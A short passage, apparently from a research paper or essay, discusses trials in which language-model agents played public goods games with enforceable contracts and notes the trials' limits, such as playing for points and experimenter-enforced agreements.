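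A fourth player would be enough for a proper test. In the four-player game that Okada restates, three players still gain by funding the good without the fourth, and the fourth does better by staying out. Language models could play this game with contracts that any three of them can sign, and experimenters could count how many stay out.

The agents in all these trials played for points. Playing with an owner's real money might make an agent more cautious about signing or more determined to find a loophole, but the trials provide no evidence on either. They also left out most of the verification problem, because the experimenters ran the programs and enforced the agreements themselves. No agent had to prove what it was running, and none had a second account from which to fund the good after a threat. The public goods game also had no private valuations, since every model was given the exact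 value of a gift to each player.
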